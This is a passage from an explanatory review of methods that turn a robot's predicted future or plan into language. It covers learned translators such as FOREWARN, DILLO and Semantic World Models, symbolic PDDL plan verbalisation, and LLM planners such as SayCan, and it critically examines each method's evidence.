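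The version without a world model used the same Llama model, tuned on the same narrations, but it had to predict the consequences of 64 actions by itself and was right only about a third of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that it helps to have a world model predict what will happen and the language model describe it.

The two versions also differ in how they were tuned, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the world model. Llama without a world model was trained with weights compressed to 4 bits, one example at a time, at a tenth of FOREWARN's learning rate, whereas FOREWARN was trained with 16-bit weights and ten examples at a time. The version without a world model also received the actions as written numbers, which language models have difficulty interpreting as movement. An adapter could have turned the numbers into vectors. *Grounded World Model* instead draws the robot's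 arm in each future position and feeds the pictures to the model.

A world model is still likely to help when recordings are scarce, because it learns from every frame by predicting the next state and reconstructing the image. A language model tuned on narrations gets only one sentence for every 64 actions, so the world model learns much more from the same recordings about what the actions do.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right in only 52% of cases even when it saw the real future, so poor predictions cannot have been the main reason it did badly. In one example, it reported that the robot was gripping the edge of a bag when the images showed it holding the middle. Unlike Llama, GPT-4o was also not trained on the narrations. No vision-language model was tuned on the decoded images, so the results do not show that latent states are a better input than images.

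Some of the same researchers have since returned to using images. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) decodes Dreamer's imagined states into images and has Gemini 3 Flash, a newer Google model, describe them. The prompts contain labelled example images and rules for the task. One rule is that the robot has grasped the cup if the wrist camera shows only part of the rim, and has missed it if the whole circle is visible. FOREWARN has to learn such rules from its narrations. Yuan and colleagues assume that the descriptions are correct and complete without checking them, so the paper gives no newer figure to compare with GPT-4o's 0.35.

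FOREWARN's own errors are harder to explain. Giving it the real future instead of the predicted one raised its accuracy by only three points, which suggests that most of its mistakes come from misreading the states or from details the encoder never captured. The world model uses 64-by-64-pixel images, in which a finger inside a cup is tiny. Yet Wu and colleagues attribute the system's failures mainly to the world model's imprecise predictions. In their 20 test cases per task, the world model was right in 80% of cup cases and 75% of bag cases, while the narration was right in 90% of cup cases and 70% of bag cases.

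These findings may be compatible. If Wu and colleagues judged both components against what really happened, at least two cup narrations were right about an outcome the world model had got wrong. A language model trained to match imagined states to real outcomes could have learned to correct some of the world model's regular mistakes. It would then gain little from seeing the real future, even though the world model was often wrong.

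FOREWARN describes only the most likely future for each plan, so a 40% chance that the cup slips would go unmentioned.

### Predicting from the present state

Pappa, Romani and colleagues (2026), in *Describe-Then-Act*, argue that a robot can do without the imagined future. Their system, DILLO, gives a language model the policy's current latent state and one action chunk, and the language model describes what will happen by the end of the chunk. A typical description is "The gripper goes left and forward, starting to approach the ball". DILLO then adds a verdict of Positive if the chunk advances the task, or Negative if the robot stalls, moves erratically or is on course to fail.

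The latent state here comes from the policy's own encoder, not from a world model. It is a vector that summarises the current observation, and the encoder was trained only to help the policy choose actions, so the language model has to do the predicting.

Pappa and colleagues collected their training data in two robot-arm simulators. In MetaWorld, they used a separate reinforcement-learning policy for each of three tasks. In LIBERO, they used policies that imitate demonstrations and follow written instructions, on five collections of tasks. To get a range of failures, they recorded policies at different stages of training, with success rates of about 20%, 50% and 80%, and sometimes added noise to the observations.

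The narrator, called the teacher, is a vision-language model that writes a description and a verdict for each chunk after it has been recorded. It receives the images from the whole chunk, the exact positions of the gripper and the objects, and whether the chunk led to success. The student, DILLO, learns to produce the same text from only the latent state and the actions, so it has to forecast what the teacher could observe.

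The student is one of Google's Gemma models, with either 1 billion or 4 billion parameters. One adapter turns the latent state into a word-sized vector, and another does the same for the whole action chunk. Training has three stages:

1. **Adapters only.** The language model stays frozen while the adapters learn to produce vectors from which it can write the teacher's descriptions.
2. **Descriptions.** LoRA now adjusts the language model as well, on the same descriptions.
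3. **Verdicts.** The model writes a description and then a verdict, and training reduces the errors in both.

The loss in the last stage is the sum of the two errors, with a weight λ on the verdict:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{desc}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}}$$

The order of the stages is meant to keep the language model stable while it adapts to an unfamiliar kind of input. When the 4-billion-parameter version was used for choosing actions in LIBERO, skipping the first two stages lowered the robot's average success rate from 78.9% to 73.5%.

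DILLO takes 0.26 to 0.38 seconds per decision, compared with 3.7 seconds for FOREWARN. Most of the gain must come from using a smaller language model that outputs its verdict along with the description. In FOREWARN, Llama takes 1.3 seconds to write the narrations and another 2.3 to choose between them. The world model takes only 0.1 seconds, and FOREWARN never renders the future as images. Pappa and colleagues instead attribute DILLO's speed to not simulating the future.

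### The latent sufficiency hypothesis

DILLO can only work if the present state and the actions contain enough information about the outcome. Pappa and colleagues call this the latent sufficiency hypothesis and express it with mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(o_{t:t+k};\, y_{t+k}) \approx I\big((z_t, a_{t:t+k});\, y_{t+k}\big)$$

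The left side contains the observations *o* from the start of the chunk to its end, and the right side contains the policy's latent state *z* at the start and the planned actions *a*. The outcome *y* is the description and the verdict. The hypothesis is that the starting latent state and the planned actions alone provide about as much information about the outcome as the full sequence of observations.

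This cannot hold when the outcome depends on chance. If a teleporter has two equally likely destinations, seeing where the agent arrives provides one bit of information about the destination, while the starting state and the action provide none. A simulated robot arm is much more predictable, so the hypothesis is more likely to hold there.

The latent state also has to contain the information that determines the outcome. Pappa and colleagues argue that it will, because a policy can't act well without representing the shapes, distances and contacts that its task involves. But this argument covers only what matters for the task. A policy that learned to open a drawer doesn't need to represent a glass standing on top of the cabinet, and if the glass is not in the latent state, DILLO cannot predict that it will fall.

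Pappa and colleagues scored the descriptions in two ways. For the movement score, a program extracts directions from the text, such as "left" or "approaching the object", and checks them against the simulator. For the fact score, a language model splits the teacher's description into separate facts and judges how far DILLO's text supports each one. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter models. The "prompted" column shows the better of two untrained Gemma baselines. Both saw the current observation, but only one received three worked examples. The captioner is a Gemma model that also saw the observation at the end of the chunk.

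| Task | Movement: DILLO | Movement: prompted | Movement: captioner | Facts: DILLO | Facts: prompted | Facts: captioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 0.586 | 0.540 | 0.626 | 0.504 | 0.361 | 0.425 |
| Sweep-Into | 0.554 | 0.687 | 0.725 | 0.607 | 0.391 | 0.364 |
| Drawer-Open | 0.705 | 0.555 | 0.609 | 0.628 | 0.497 | 0.252 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.710 | 0.422 | 0.905 | 0.830 | 0.487 | 0.816 |
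| LIBERO-Object | 0.587 | 0.546 | 0.877 | 0.723 | 0.519 | 0.684 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 0.656 | 0.563 | 0.902 | 0.758 | 0.545 | 0.792 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.686 | 0.449 | 0.867 | 0.797 | 0.493 | 0.777 |
| LIBERO-90 | 0.650 | 0.278 | 0.713 | 0.650 | 0.278 | 0.713 |

Some of these numbers are probably misprints. The same movement scores for all five LIBERO rows also appear in a supplementary table for a different measure, which compares DILLO's text with the teacher's text rather than with the simulator. The LIBERO-90 fact scores are also identical to the movement scores. The three MetaWorld tasks at the top are therefore the most reliable evidence on movement.

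DILLO beats the prompted models on seven of eight tasks for movement and on all eight for facts. Pappa and colleagues conclude that the latent state is more informative about the future than the current image. Strictly speaking, this is impossible. The encoder computes the latent state from the observation, so it can discard information but cannot add any:

$$I\big((z_t, a_{t:t+k});\, y_{t+k}\big) \le I\big((o_t, a_{t:t+k});\, y_{t+k}\big)$$

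The comparison also does not establish that the latent state is easier to use, though it may be. DILLO was trained on the teacher's descriptions, while the baselines were given at most three examples. DILLO also receives the action chunk, which the paper does not list among the baselines' inputs. If they don't receive it, the arm's movement has to be inferred from their other inputs, whereas the actions given to DILLO nearly specify the gripper's direction. Even with these advantages, DILLO scores lower than both prompted models on Sweep-Into, with a movement score of 0.554 against 0.687 without examples and 0.630 with them.

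The captioner, which does not have to predict anything, beats DILLO for movement on seven of eight tasks. Pappa and colleagues emphasise the exception, Drawer-Open, and take it as a sign that the latent state can be a better basis for prediction than the future image. A simpler explanation is that the captioner is not very good at describing its input. On Sweep-Into, the 1-billion-parameter captioner, which reads coordinates instead of images, scored 0.271, and the 4-billion-parameter one scored 0.725. Both are given the outcome, so the gap shows how much these scores depend on the model's skill.

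DILLO does better on facts, beating the captioner on six tasks. But a text scores higher here if it mentions what the teacher mentioned, and DILLO had learned from its training data what the teacher tends to mention. The two sizes of DILLO score about the same, never more than 0.08 apart. This suggests that a larger language model would not help much, and that the limit lies in the latent states or the training data.

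DILLO's verdicts agreed with the teacher's in 88.5% of cases on average over the eight tasks. The 91.4% that Pappa and colleagues highlight is the average for MetaWorld alone. Ten people with a background in robotics also rated a sample of descriptions 3.62 out of 5 for accuracy. On the LIBERO part of the sample, DILLO agreed with the teacher's verdicts 72.1% of the time, and the human raters agreed with them 69.5% of the time. Pappa and colleagues infer that DILLO is a more reliable signal than human inspection. However, DILLO had learned to judge as the teacher does, so it may have agreed more often partly because it repeated the teacher's mistakes.

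A fairer test of the hypothesis would be to train the same language model twice on the same descriptions and action chunks, once with the latent state and once with the image. If the results were equal, the policy's encoder would have lost nothing important. The existing results support only the conclusion that the present state and the planned actions are often enough to forecast the main movements correctly over 20 simulation steps.

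### Answering questions about the future

Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic World Models*, also leave the prediction to a language model, but they give it the camera image and ask it a question. Each training example has four parts:

$$(S_i,\; a_{i:j},\; Q_{S_j},\; A_{S_j}), \qquad j = i + h$$

$S_i$ is the image at step *i*, and $a_{i:j}$ are the actions from there to step *j*. The question *Q* and the answer *A* are about the situation at step *j*. In LangTable, a simulator in which a peg pushes coloured blocks around a table, the question might be "Is the red star touching the blue cube?" The model is given the image from before the peg moves and has to answer about the situation after the actions. The horizon *h* varies from 0 to 20 steps, or up to two seconds.

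The narrator is a program that words each question in several ways and works out the answers from the simulator's record of where everything is. Real robots have no such record, so Berg and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model could work out the answers instead. Gemini Embodied Reasoning, a Google model for robotics, correctly answered 90% of questions in LangTable, 92% in OGBench (a simulator in which an arm stacks cubes) and 87% in a small set of recordings of real robots.

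The model itself is PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. A new matrix turns each action into a word-sized vector, and the model receives the image, the actions and the question in that order. Training adjusts all the weights to make the correct answer more probable:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(A_{S_j} \mid S_i,\, a_{i:j},\, Q_{S_j})$$

When an outcome depends on chance, a model gets the lowest average loss by matching its probabilities to how often each answer is correct. The probabilities from a Semantic World Model can therefore show how uncertain the outcome is, which the translation of a single rollout cannot do.

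However, the probabilities need correcting before anyone relies on them. In most scenes few blocks touch, so nearly all answers to questions about touching are "no". Berg and colleagues repeated the rarer answers during training until "yes" and "no" were balanced. This stops the model from always answering "no", but it also inflates the probability of rare events. If 10% of the answers to some type of question are "yes", balancing them multiplies the odds of "yes" by nine, so an event with a true chance of 10% gets a probability of 50%. Anyone who knows how often each answer was repeated can easily correct for this.

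Berg and colleagues measured accuracy on recordings of skilled behaviour. They compared models trained on skilled behaviour, on poor behaviour such as random movements, and on a mixture:

| Training data | LangTable | LangTable, new blocks | OGBench | OGBench, new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor behaviour | 86.0% | 82.0% | 90.8% | 85.6% |
| Skilled behaviour | 91.3% | 86.5% | 96.5% | 87.3% |
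| Mixture | 92.9% | 88.3% | 96.9% | 88.2% |

The new blocks have combinations of colour and shape that do not appear in the training data. Accuracy falls by about five points with new blocks and nine with a new background, so the model works fairly well in unfamiliar scenes. It learns a good deal about the effects of actions even from random movements.

It is less clear how much of this accuracy comes from prediction. A model that ignored the actions and described the current image would also get many answers right, because little changes in two seconds and a question with a horizon of 0 is about the present. Berg and colleagues compare kinds of training data, but a version without the actions would be needed to show how much the model foresees. The share of "yes" answers in the test would also be needed, since a high share of either answer makes guessing easier.

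The owner of a household robot can ask a Semantic World Model directly whether the glass will fall, which partly solves the problem of a narrator's omissions. But the owner still has to think of the question, and the answer is trustworthy only if the model was trained on questions of that type. Berg and colleagues used just over a dozen types, all with yes-or-no answers, such as whether two blocks are touching or whether the gripper holds a cube.

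Separate answers may also contradict each other. Suppose a glass is equally likely to end up on the shelf or on the floor. Because the model answers each question independently, it might say "yes" to both places. A translated rollout describes a single future, so its parts fit together even if that future never happens.

### Whose expectation the words report

In a Dreamer agent, the policy learns inside the world model and acts on its latent states, so a translated rollout describes the future in which the agent was trained to act. FOREWARN's diffusion policy instead learned from demonstrations and would propose the same actions without the world model. The narration therefore describes a separate model's prediction of what the policy's plan will do. FOREWARN as a whole does use that prediction, because its language model uses the narrations to choose which plan the robot carries out.

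DILLO seems to come closer to the policy, since it reads the policy's own vector, and Pappa and colleagues describe it as decoding the agent's "state of mind". But a state from which one can predict the future need not contain a prediction, just as a forecaster can predict rain from a map that shows only pressure and wind. In DILLO, the language model makes the prediction, which it learned to do from the teacher. The Negative verdicts show the difference most clearly, because if DILLO reported the policy's own expectations, every such verdict would mean that the policy had proposed an action it expected to fail.

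Some policies may internally predict how their environment will change. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) studied a policy that turns images and instructions into robot actions. They trained small networks, called probes, to predict from the policy's internal activity how the state of the environment would change from one step to the next. These probes did better than probes that used only a representation of the current state, and there were hints that this ability grows during training. This suggests that the policy computes something about the next state, but does not show that it uses this information to choose actions. DILLO's training does not specifically target this information.

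A robot with a Semantic World Model chooses its actions using the model's predicted answers to questions about the future. The planner looks for actions that make the desired answers more probable, such as "yes" to whether the red star is touching the blue cube. If the owner asks about something else, such as the glass, the same network answers, but the planner didn't use that answer to choose the robot's actions.

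An owner who only wants to know whether the glass will survive can use a separate forecaster, which may well be more accurate than the robot's own expectation. But an engineer who wants to know why the robot went ahead needs the forecast the robot based its choice on. The accuracies below come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the systems.

| | FOREWARN | DILLO | Semantic World Model |
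|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the language model | 16 imagined latent states | The policy's current latent state and an action chunk | An image, actions and a question |
| What makes the prediction | A frozen Dreamer world model | The language model | The vision-language model |
| Narrator | People | A vision-language model with simulator data | A program with simulator data |
| Output | One sentence | A description and a verdict | Yes or no |
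| Tested on | A real robot arm | Simulated arms | Simulated arms |
| Accuracy | 82% of sentences correct | Fact scores of 0.50 to 0.83 (4-billion-parameter version) | 93% to 97% of answers correct in familiar scenes |

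## Turning a symbolic plan into sentences

A language model has to learn what a robot's vectors mean before it can describe them. A symbolic planner avoids this problem because every state it predicts is a list of facts that already have names. The planner works from a two-part description in PDDL. The domain lists the kinds of fact that can be true and the actions that can change them. The problem lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal.

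### A delivery in two steps

Suppose a robot called Tomo is in a storeroom, holding a parcel that has to go to the front desk. The domain needs two actions:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?r - robot ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (robot_at ?r ?from)
  :effect (and (not (robot_at ?r ?from))
               (robot_at ?r ?to)))

(:action put_down
  :parameters (?r - robot ?i - item ?p - place)
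  :precondition (and (robot_at ?r ?p)
                     (holding ?r ?i))
  :effect (and (not (holding ?r ?i))
               (item_at ?i ?p)))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders that the planner replaces with particular robots, items and places. The precondition must be true before the robot can carry out the action. The effects are the facts that the action makes true and, after the word "not", the facts it makes false.

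Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, define a state as a set of facts, and any fact outside the set counts as false. To get from a state *s* to the state *s′* after an action *a*, one removes the facts on the action's delete list and adds those on its add list:

$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}_a) \cup \text{add}_a$$

The goal here is `(item_at parcel desk)`, and the shortest plan has two steps:

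| Step | Facts that are true afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | `(robot_at tomo storeroom)`, `(holding tomo parcel)` |
| `(move tomo storeroom desk)` | `(robot_at tomo desk)`, `(holding tomo parcel)` |
| `(put_down tomo parcel desk)` | `(robot_at tomo desk)`, `(item_at parcel desk)` |

The parcel is still in the gripper after the move because none of the move's effects change that. Checking that a plan works means computing these states, so getting them takes no extra computation. A program needs only one phrase for each kind of fact to turn the last row into "Tomo is at the desk, and the parcel is at the desk."

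### How much of the plan to put into words

A real plan may have dozens of steps and hundreds of facts, and different people want to hear different parts of it. In *Verbalization*, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016) noticed this with a robot that escorted visitors and carried objects through several connected buildings. The researchers wanted a full account of each trip, while someone in an office might only want to know what the robot did nearby.

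They used three settings to describe how accounts of a route can differ. Abstraction is the vocabulary, which ranges from map coordinates to distances and turns to the names of rooms and corridors. Locality is the part of the route the account covers: all of it, one building or floor, or the area around a landmark. Specificity is the amount of detail, from a single overview to a phrase for every stretch of the route.

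For one trip from the third floor to the seventh, the most detailed account that used rooms and corridors had seven parts, including a lift, a bridge and a kitchen. With other settings, the same trip became "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor". Rosenthal and colleagues generated accounts of 24 routes with all 36 combinations of settings. The detailed accounts averaged 55 to 104 words, and the overviews 10 to 18. This confirmed that the settings changed the text, but nobody tested whether each version was useful to the people it was meant for.

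A route is an easy plan to describe because only the robot's location changes. *PlanVerb* (Canal, Krivić and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to plans in any PDDL domain and added a fourth setting, explanation, which controls how many reasons the text gives for each action.

### From a tagged action to a finished sentence

PlanVerb has no ready-made sentences. Instead, whoever writes the domain adds tags to each action and each kind of fact, giving the verb, the subject and the other parts of a sentence. In PlanVerb's format, the tags for Tomo's move could be:

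```
; verb = go / travel
; subject = ?r
; prep = from the ?from
; prep = to the ?to !
```

A slash separates alternatives, and the program picks one at random to make the text less repetitive. The program keeps any phrase with an exclamation mark, even in the shortest version.

Suppose the storeroom opens onto a corridor, so that Tomo needs two moves to reach the desk. PlanVerb turns the plan into a sentence as follows:

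1. **It merges repeated actions.** The corridor is where one move ends and the next begins, so the two become a single move from the storeroom to the desk, with the corridor as a stop on the way. Similarly, three actions that grasp three different objects become one action that grasps all three.
2. **It finds the causal links.** There is a causal link between two actions if one makes a precondition of the other true. Tomo can only put the parcel down at the desk after moving there, so putting it down is the reason for the move.
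3. **It applies the settings.** At the lowest explanation level, the text gives no reasons. Higher levels add the action that comes next as a result, then later actions that achieve a goal, then the goals themselves, and finally every remaining causal link.
4. **It fills in the tags.** The subject is Tomo, the verb is "travel", and a software library puts it in the future tense. The tags for putting down an item and for an item's location supply the reason and the goal in the same way.
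5. **It joins the parts** with stock phrases such as "so" and "to achieve the goal of".

The result is "Tomo will travel from the storeroom to the desk (via corridor) so Tomo can leave the parcel at the desk to achieve the goal of the parcel being at the desk." The sentence is clumsy, and Canal and colleagues suggest that pronouns would improve it. But a person can trace each part back to the plan or the domain.

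Causal links are most useful when an action and its purpose are far apart. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. It did this to prepare for the evening peak in demand, when the network would have been too heavily loaded to reconfigure. An engineer who read only the list of actions would have had trouble seeing the connection.

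### What the survey tested

Canal and colleagues showed 42 people two descriptions of the same plan, in which two robots worked in an office. One listed every step in order without giving reasons, and the other included causal links and goals. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about why certain actions were in the plan. With the description that gave reasons, over 80% answered correctly, and 98% did on the easiest question. With the other description, about half answered correctly, and 20% to 40% said they did not know.

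PlanVerb had also merged repeated actions in the description with reasons, so part of the improvement may have come from a shorter, better organised text. The difference is large enough that the reasons probably account for most of it. However, the questions were about the same reasons that one text gave and the other left out. The survey therefore suggests that people find it hard to work out an action's purpose from a bare list of steps, and easy to find it in a text that states it. The survey included no questions about what the office would look like after the plan was carried out.

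PlanVerb would not have helped much with that question, because Canal and colleagues left the conditions and effects of actions to future work. Tomo's sentence includes only one fact about the final state, which is the goal. If the domain included a fire door that stayed open after Tomo went through, the planner would predict an open door, but the sentence would still leave it out. This omission is much easier to fix than a gap in a learned translator's training sentences, because the fact is already in the predicted state and has a name, so the program only has to print it.

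In *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments* (2021), Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues present a system that does report some effects of an underwater robot's actions. Before the mission, the system describes the initial state and the goal in words. It then reports each action as it starts, and what has changed once the action is complete. For example, the user reads that the robot is moving from one point to another, and later that it is now at the second point. These reports come too late for the user to object to an effect, but the system could use the same sentence in the future tense beforehand, since the planner has already computed the result.

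### Which steps to say first

Describing a plan's steps in order is a slow way to tell someone what a robot is trying to do, because the first steps are often ones like leaving the room, which could serve many goals. In *Verbal explanations by collaborating robot teams*, Singh, Baranwal and colleagues (2020) chose what their robots said using the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that a speaker should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Persiani and Hellström turned a similar idea into a calculation in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025, first presented in 2022).

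They start from the plans that a user thinks the robot might have, each with a probability. The most informative set of steps *o* is the one that most increases the probability of the robot's actual plan $\pi_R$:

$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{o}\; \Big(\log P(o \mid \pi_R) - \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[P(o \mid \pi)\big]\Big)$$

The first term makes sure that the steps belong to the robot's plan. The second is an average over all the plans the user considers possible, and it lowers the score of steps that many of those plans share. Suppose a user thinks four plans of equal length are equally likely. Hearing a step that occurs in all four leaves the probability of the right plan at 25%. A step that occurs in the right plan and one other raises it to 50%, and a step that occurs only in the right plan raises it to 100%.

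Persiani and Hellström tested this with ten people and a simulated warehouse, where a robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. Participants read the plan one sentence at a time and guessed the robot's goal after each sentence. One description began with the robot going to the central corridor when given in plan order, but in the informative order it began with the robot grabbing a red circle, then a blue cube, then leaving by the bottom door. After a fifth of the plan, or about two sentences, participants who read the informative order guessed correctly 85% of the time. Participants needed about half the plan to reach that accuracy in reverse order, and nearly all of it in plan order.

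The steps that scored highest were mostly those that achieved part of the goal. A symbolic planner's input includes an explicit goal, so a robot could get much of the benefit by stating that goal first and then giving the steps in order. The calculation assumes that the robot knows which plans the user has in mind, which was easy to arrange in the experiment but would be hard in a real warehouse.

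Learning a robot's goal is also different from learning about its side effects. If all four possible plans leave the fire door open, hearing about the door does not help the user guess which plan the robot has. The formula would therefore put the door near the end, even if it is the only part of the plan the user would object to.

### Language models as paraphrasers

Sentences built from tags are stiff, so researchers often have a language model write them instead. *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators* (2024) describes LLM+P, a system in which a language model turns a user's request into a PDDL problem, a symbolic planner solves it, and the language model puts the finished plan into English. *Cross-Domain Demo-to-Code via Neurosymbolic Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) includes a prompt for this final translation, with instructions to write clear, numbered steps, "preserving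 the order and intention of each action".

The resulting text is easier to read, but it no longer follows from the plan by fixed rules, and researchers have hardly tested whether it is still correct. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) used a program to write texts comparing 18 runs of an inspection task in pairs, based on a database of facts such as how long each run took. A language model then shortened these texts. At the highest level of detail, the average length fell from 1,789 words to 132, and the short versions scored as much easier to read on a standard readability formula.

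To check whether the meaning had been preserved, they compared how often each word appeared in the two versions and scored the similarity from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.79 at the highest level of detail. This measure can detect a change of subject, but it ignores word order, so "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" would score 1.

In *PLANTS* (2024), Pallagani, Srivastava and Gupta asked ten people to rank summaries of several alternative plans for the same goal. For plans from a symbolic planner, the participants ranked GPT-4o's summary first 76% of the time. Pallagani and colleagues did not test whether anyone could carry out the summarised plans, and they describe invented content as an unsolved problem.

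A larger study suggests that better wording may not lead to better decisions. Fouilhé and colleagues had 131 people plan a family's afternoon with a symbolic planner that could explain which activities were incompatible. Half of them read explanations in fixed wording, and half could talk to a language model that rephrased the planner's explanations. The language-model group found the explanations more helpful and asked half as many questions, but its plans scored only slightly higher on average (20.8 against 20.5 out of 27), and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers did not measure whether the language model's summaries were correct.

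A designer who wants readable text without losing the guarantee could show users both the paraphrase and the sentence built from tags, so they can compare the two.

### Language models as authors of the planning model

Writing a PDDL description takes time and training, so researchers have also tried using language models to do it. *NL2Plan* (Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp, 2024) uses GPT-4 to produce a complete description from a few sentences of ordinary text. GPT-4 lists the types of object, arranges them in a hierarchy, lists the actions in words, writes each action in PDDL, and then writes the initial state and the goal. After each stage, a person or a second copy of GPT-4 can suggest corrections. A symbolic planner then looks for a plan.

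NL2Plan solved 10 of 15 tasks, while GPT-4 solved only 2 when it wrote the plans itself. For some of the harder tasks, Gestrin and colleagues added missing actions and kinds of fact by hand. In two of NL2Plan's five failures, the planner reported that there was no plan, so the user would have known about the failure. In the other three, it returned a plan that was valid for a faulty description. In one task, about changing a tyre, GPT-4 had written that the boot of the car was open when it was closed. A plan based on that description would not need a step for opening the boot, so even a perfect translation of the plan would not mention one.

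*On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024) found a similar pattern with 100 problems about stacking blocks. GPT-4o wrote descriptions that a planner could solve for 64 of them, and 60 of the resulting plans were correct. When GPT-4o planned directly, it was right 33 times. The four incorrect plans matter for plan verbalisation because nothing in their wording would distinguish them from the 60 correct ones.

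These descriptions were based on text that followed PDDL almost word for word. With more natural text, the models did worse, partly because people leave out what seems obvious. Someone explaining how to pick up a block is unlikely to mention that the hand is no longer empty afterwards, but a planner without this fact may pick up a second block with the same hand.

Newer results are better for parts of the job. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six language models goals that video game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best reached 96%. But a goal is much easier to write than a domain, because the domain already defines the kinds of fact a goal can use. For whole domains, recent systems such as the one in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements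 for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) check individual actions and complete plans, and revise the domain description in response.

The usual tests of these systems are not strict enough for plan verbalisation. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a benchmark with 23 domains, in which a language model writes the PDDL and a simulator runs the resulting plan. Because the model may describe the domain in its own way, the benchmark checks only whether the plan works. That is reasonable for a test of planning, but a plan can work even if the domain description leaves out a side effect. If the domain did not include the fire door, Tomo would still deliver the parcel and pass the test, but no description of the plan could warn anyone about the door. A test for plan verbalisation would also have to compare the predicted facts with the simulator's state after each step.

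### Correct for the written model

If the tags are right and no language model rewrites the text, every sentence follows from the plan and the PDDL description. None of the learned translators can guarantee this. But the guarantee covers only the translation, and the description can fail to match the world in several ways.

The description may be wrong about an effect. In Tomo's domain, putting down the parcel always leaves it on the desk, so the sentence is false if the parcel slides off. Basic PDDL gives each action a single outcome, so the description sounds equally certain for a gripper that drops one parcel in ten and one that never drops any. PlanVerb accepts plans in RDDL, a language that can express chance, but the software it relies on may not capture the causal links and goals in those plans properly.

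The initial state may also leave out a fact. Unlisted facts count as false, so if the domain has a fact for locked doors but nobody records that the corridor door is locked, the planner plans as if Tomo can get through.

The hardest gaps to notice are things the domain has no word for. If there is a vase on the desk and the domain does not include vases, the plan contains no prediction about the vase, and Tomo may push it off with the parcel. The planner also cannot deliberately choose a spot for the parcel that avoids the vase.

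While carrying out a plan, a robot can sometimes discover that its description no longer holds. Fox and colleagues explain how ROSPlan, the planning software that PlanVerb also uses, keeps a list of the fixed facts that a plan depends on, such as which places are connected. If new information contradicts one of them, the software alerts the planner. Gavriilidis and colleagues' underwater robot also tells the user what has happened. In their example, the robot detects a water leak while turning a valve. It tells the user that the action "has been cancelled" and that there is a high-risk leak, and the planner produces a new plan that begins with repairs. This works because the domain includes a fact for whether the hardware is stable, and no such check would cover something the domain leaves out, such as the vase.

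### Why warehouses suit this method

People have already described most of a warehouse in symbols. Shelves have numbers, goods have barcodes, and robots follow marked routes. The robots perform only a few kinds of action, which engineers have made reliable, so an action such as "the robot puts the box on shelf 14" usually has the predicted effect. Scanners record what happened in the same terms, which makes errors easy to find. The operator can also keep unexpected objects out of the way and correct the description when the layout changes.

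Almost none of this holds for a robot that learns from camera images to wipe a table. Someone would have to decide which facts matter, build a classifier to tell from an image whether each one is true, and write down how every action changes them. This would be feasible for some facts, such as whether the glass is on the table. But how wet the surface will be, or where the crumbs will go, depends on continuous quantities like pressure and the dampness of the cloth, which a list of conditions and effects can only represent roughly. The robot's actions are also small arm movements, none of which has a named effect as `put_down` does.

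A symbolic description would not explain an agent that learned from pixels, even in a game like Crafter, where the rules are simple enough to write down. The agent would choose its actions with its own network, so sentences from the symbolic planner would describe a plan the agent was not following.

One robot can also use the two methods at different levels. A symbolic planner can decide to take the parcel to the desk and leave it there, while a learned policy controls the arm. The sentence about the parcel still follows from the symbolic plan, but predicting what the arm will do to the vase takes a learned model, because that depends on the policy.

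## Plans written by a language model

A large language model can write a plan directly in English, so nobody has to train a translator or list the effects of every action. The sentences are themselves the plan, so they can't misreport a separate one. But the model must also predict the resulting states, and Barker and Leonetti doubt that it has any basis for doing so.

### From a request to a sequence of skills

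A robot can only carry out the short tasks it has learned, called skills, such as picking up a sponge or opening a drawer. An LLM planner is a language model that writes the agent's plan as text, choosing skills and putting them in order. Its prompt contains the user's request and usually some information about what the robot can do or what is in the room. For example, the prompt in *HELP* (2025), a planner for home robots, contains instructions to divide a task into subgoals and a list of the objects involved. The robot's software then has to match each step with a skill.

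A model that writes freely may propose steps that match no skill. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, give the example of a user who has spilled a drink. A language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no help if the robot can't use one. Their system, SayCan, has the model choose from a fixed list instead. Each skill on the list has a short description ℓ, and the model computes how probable each description is as the next step for the request *i*. A separate network, the affordance function, estimates the probability that the robot would complete the skill (*c*) from its current state *s*. SayCan picks the skill with the highest product:

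$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell}\; p(c \mid s, \ell)\; p(\ell \mid i)$$

The language model might give "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If there is no sponge in view, the affordance function might give them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. SayCan then adds this step to the prompt and scores all the skills again, until the model chooses "done". Ahn and colleagues tested it on 101 tasks with a real robot in a kitchen, and the affordance scores nearly doubled its performance.

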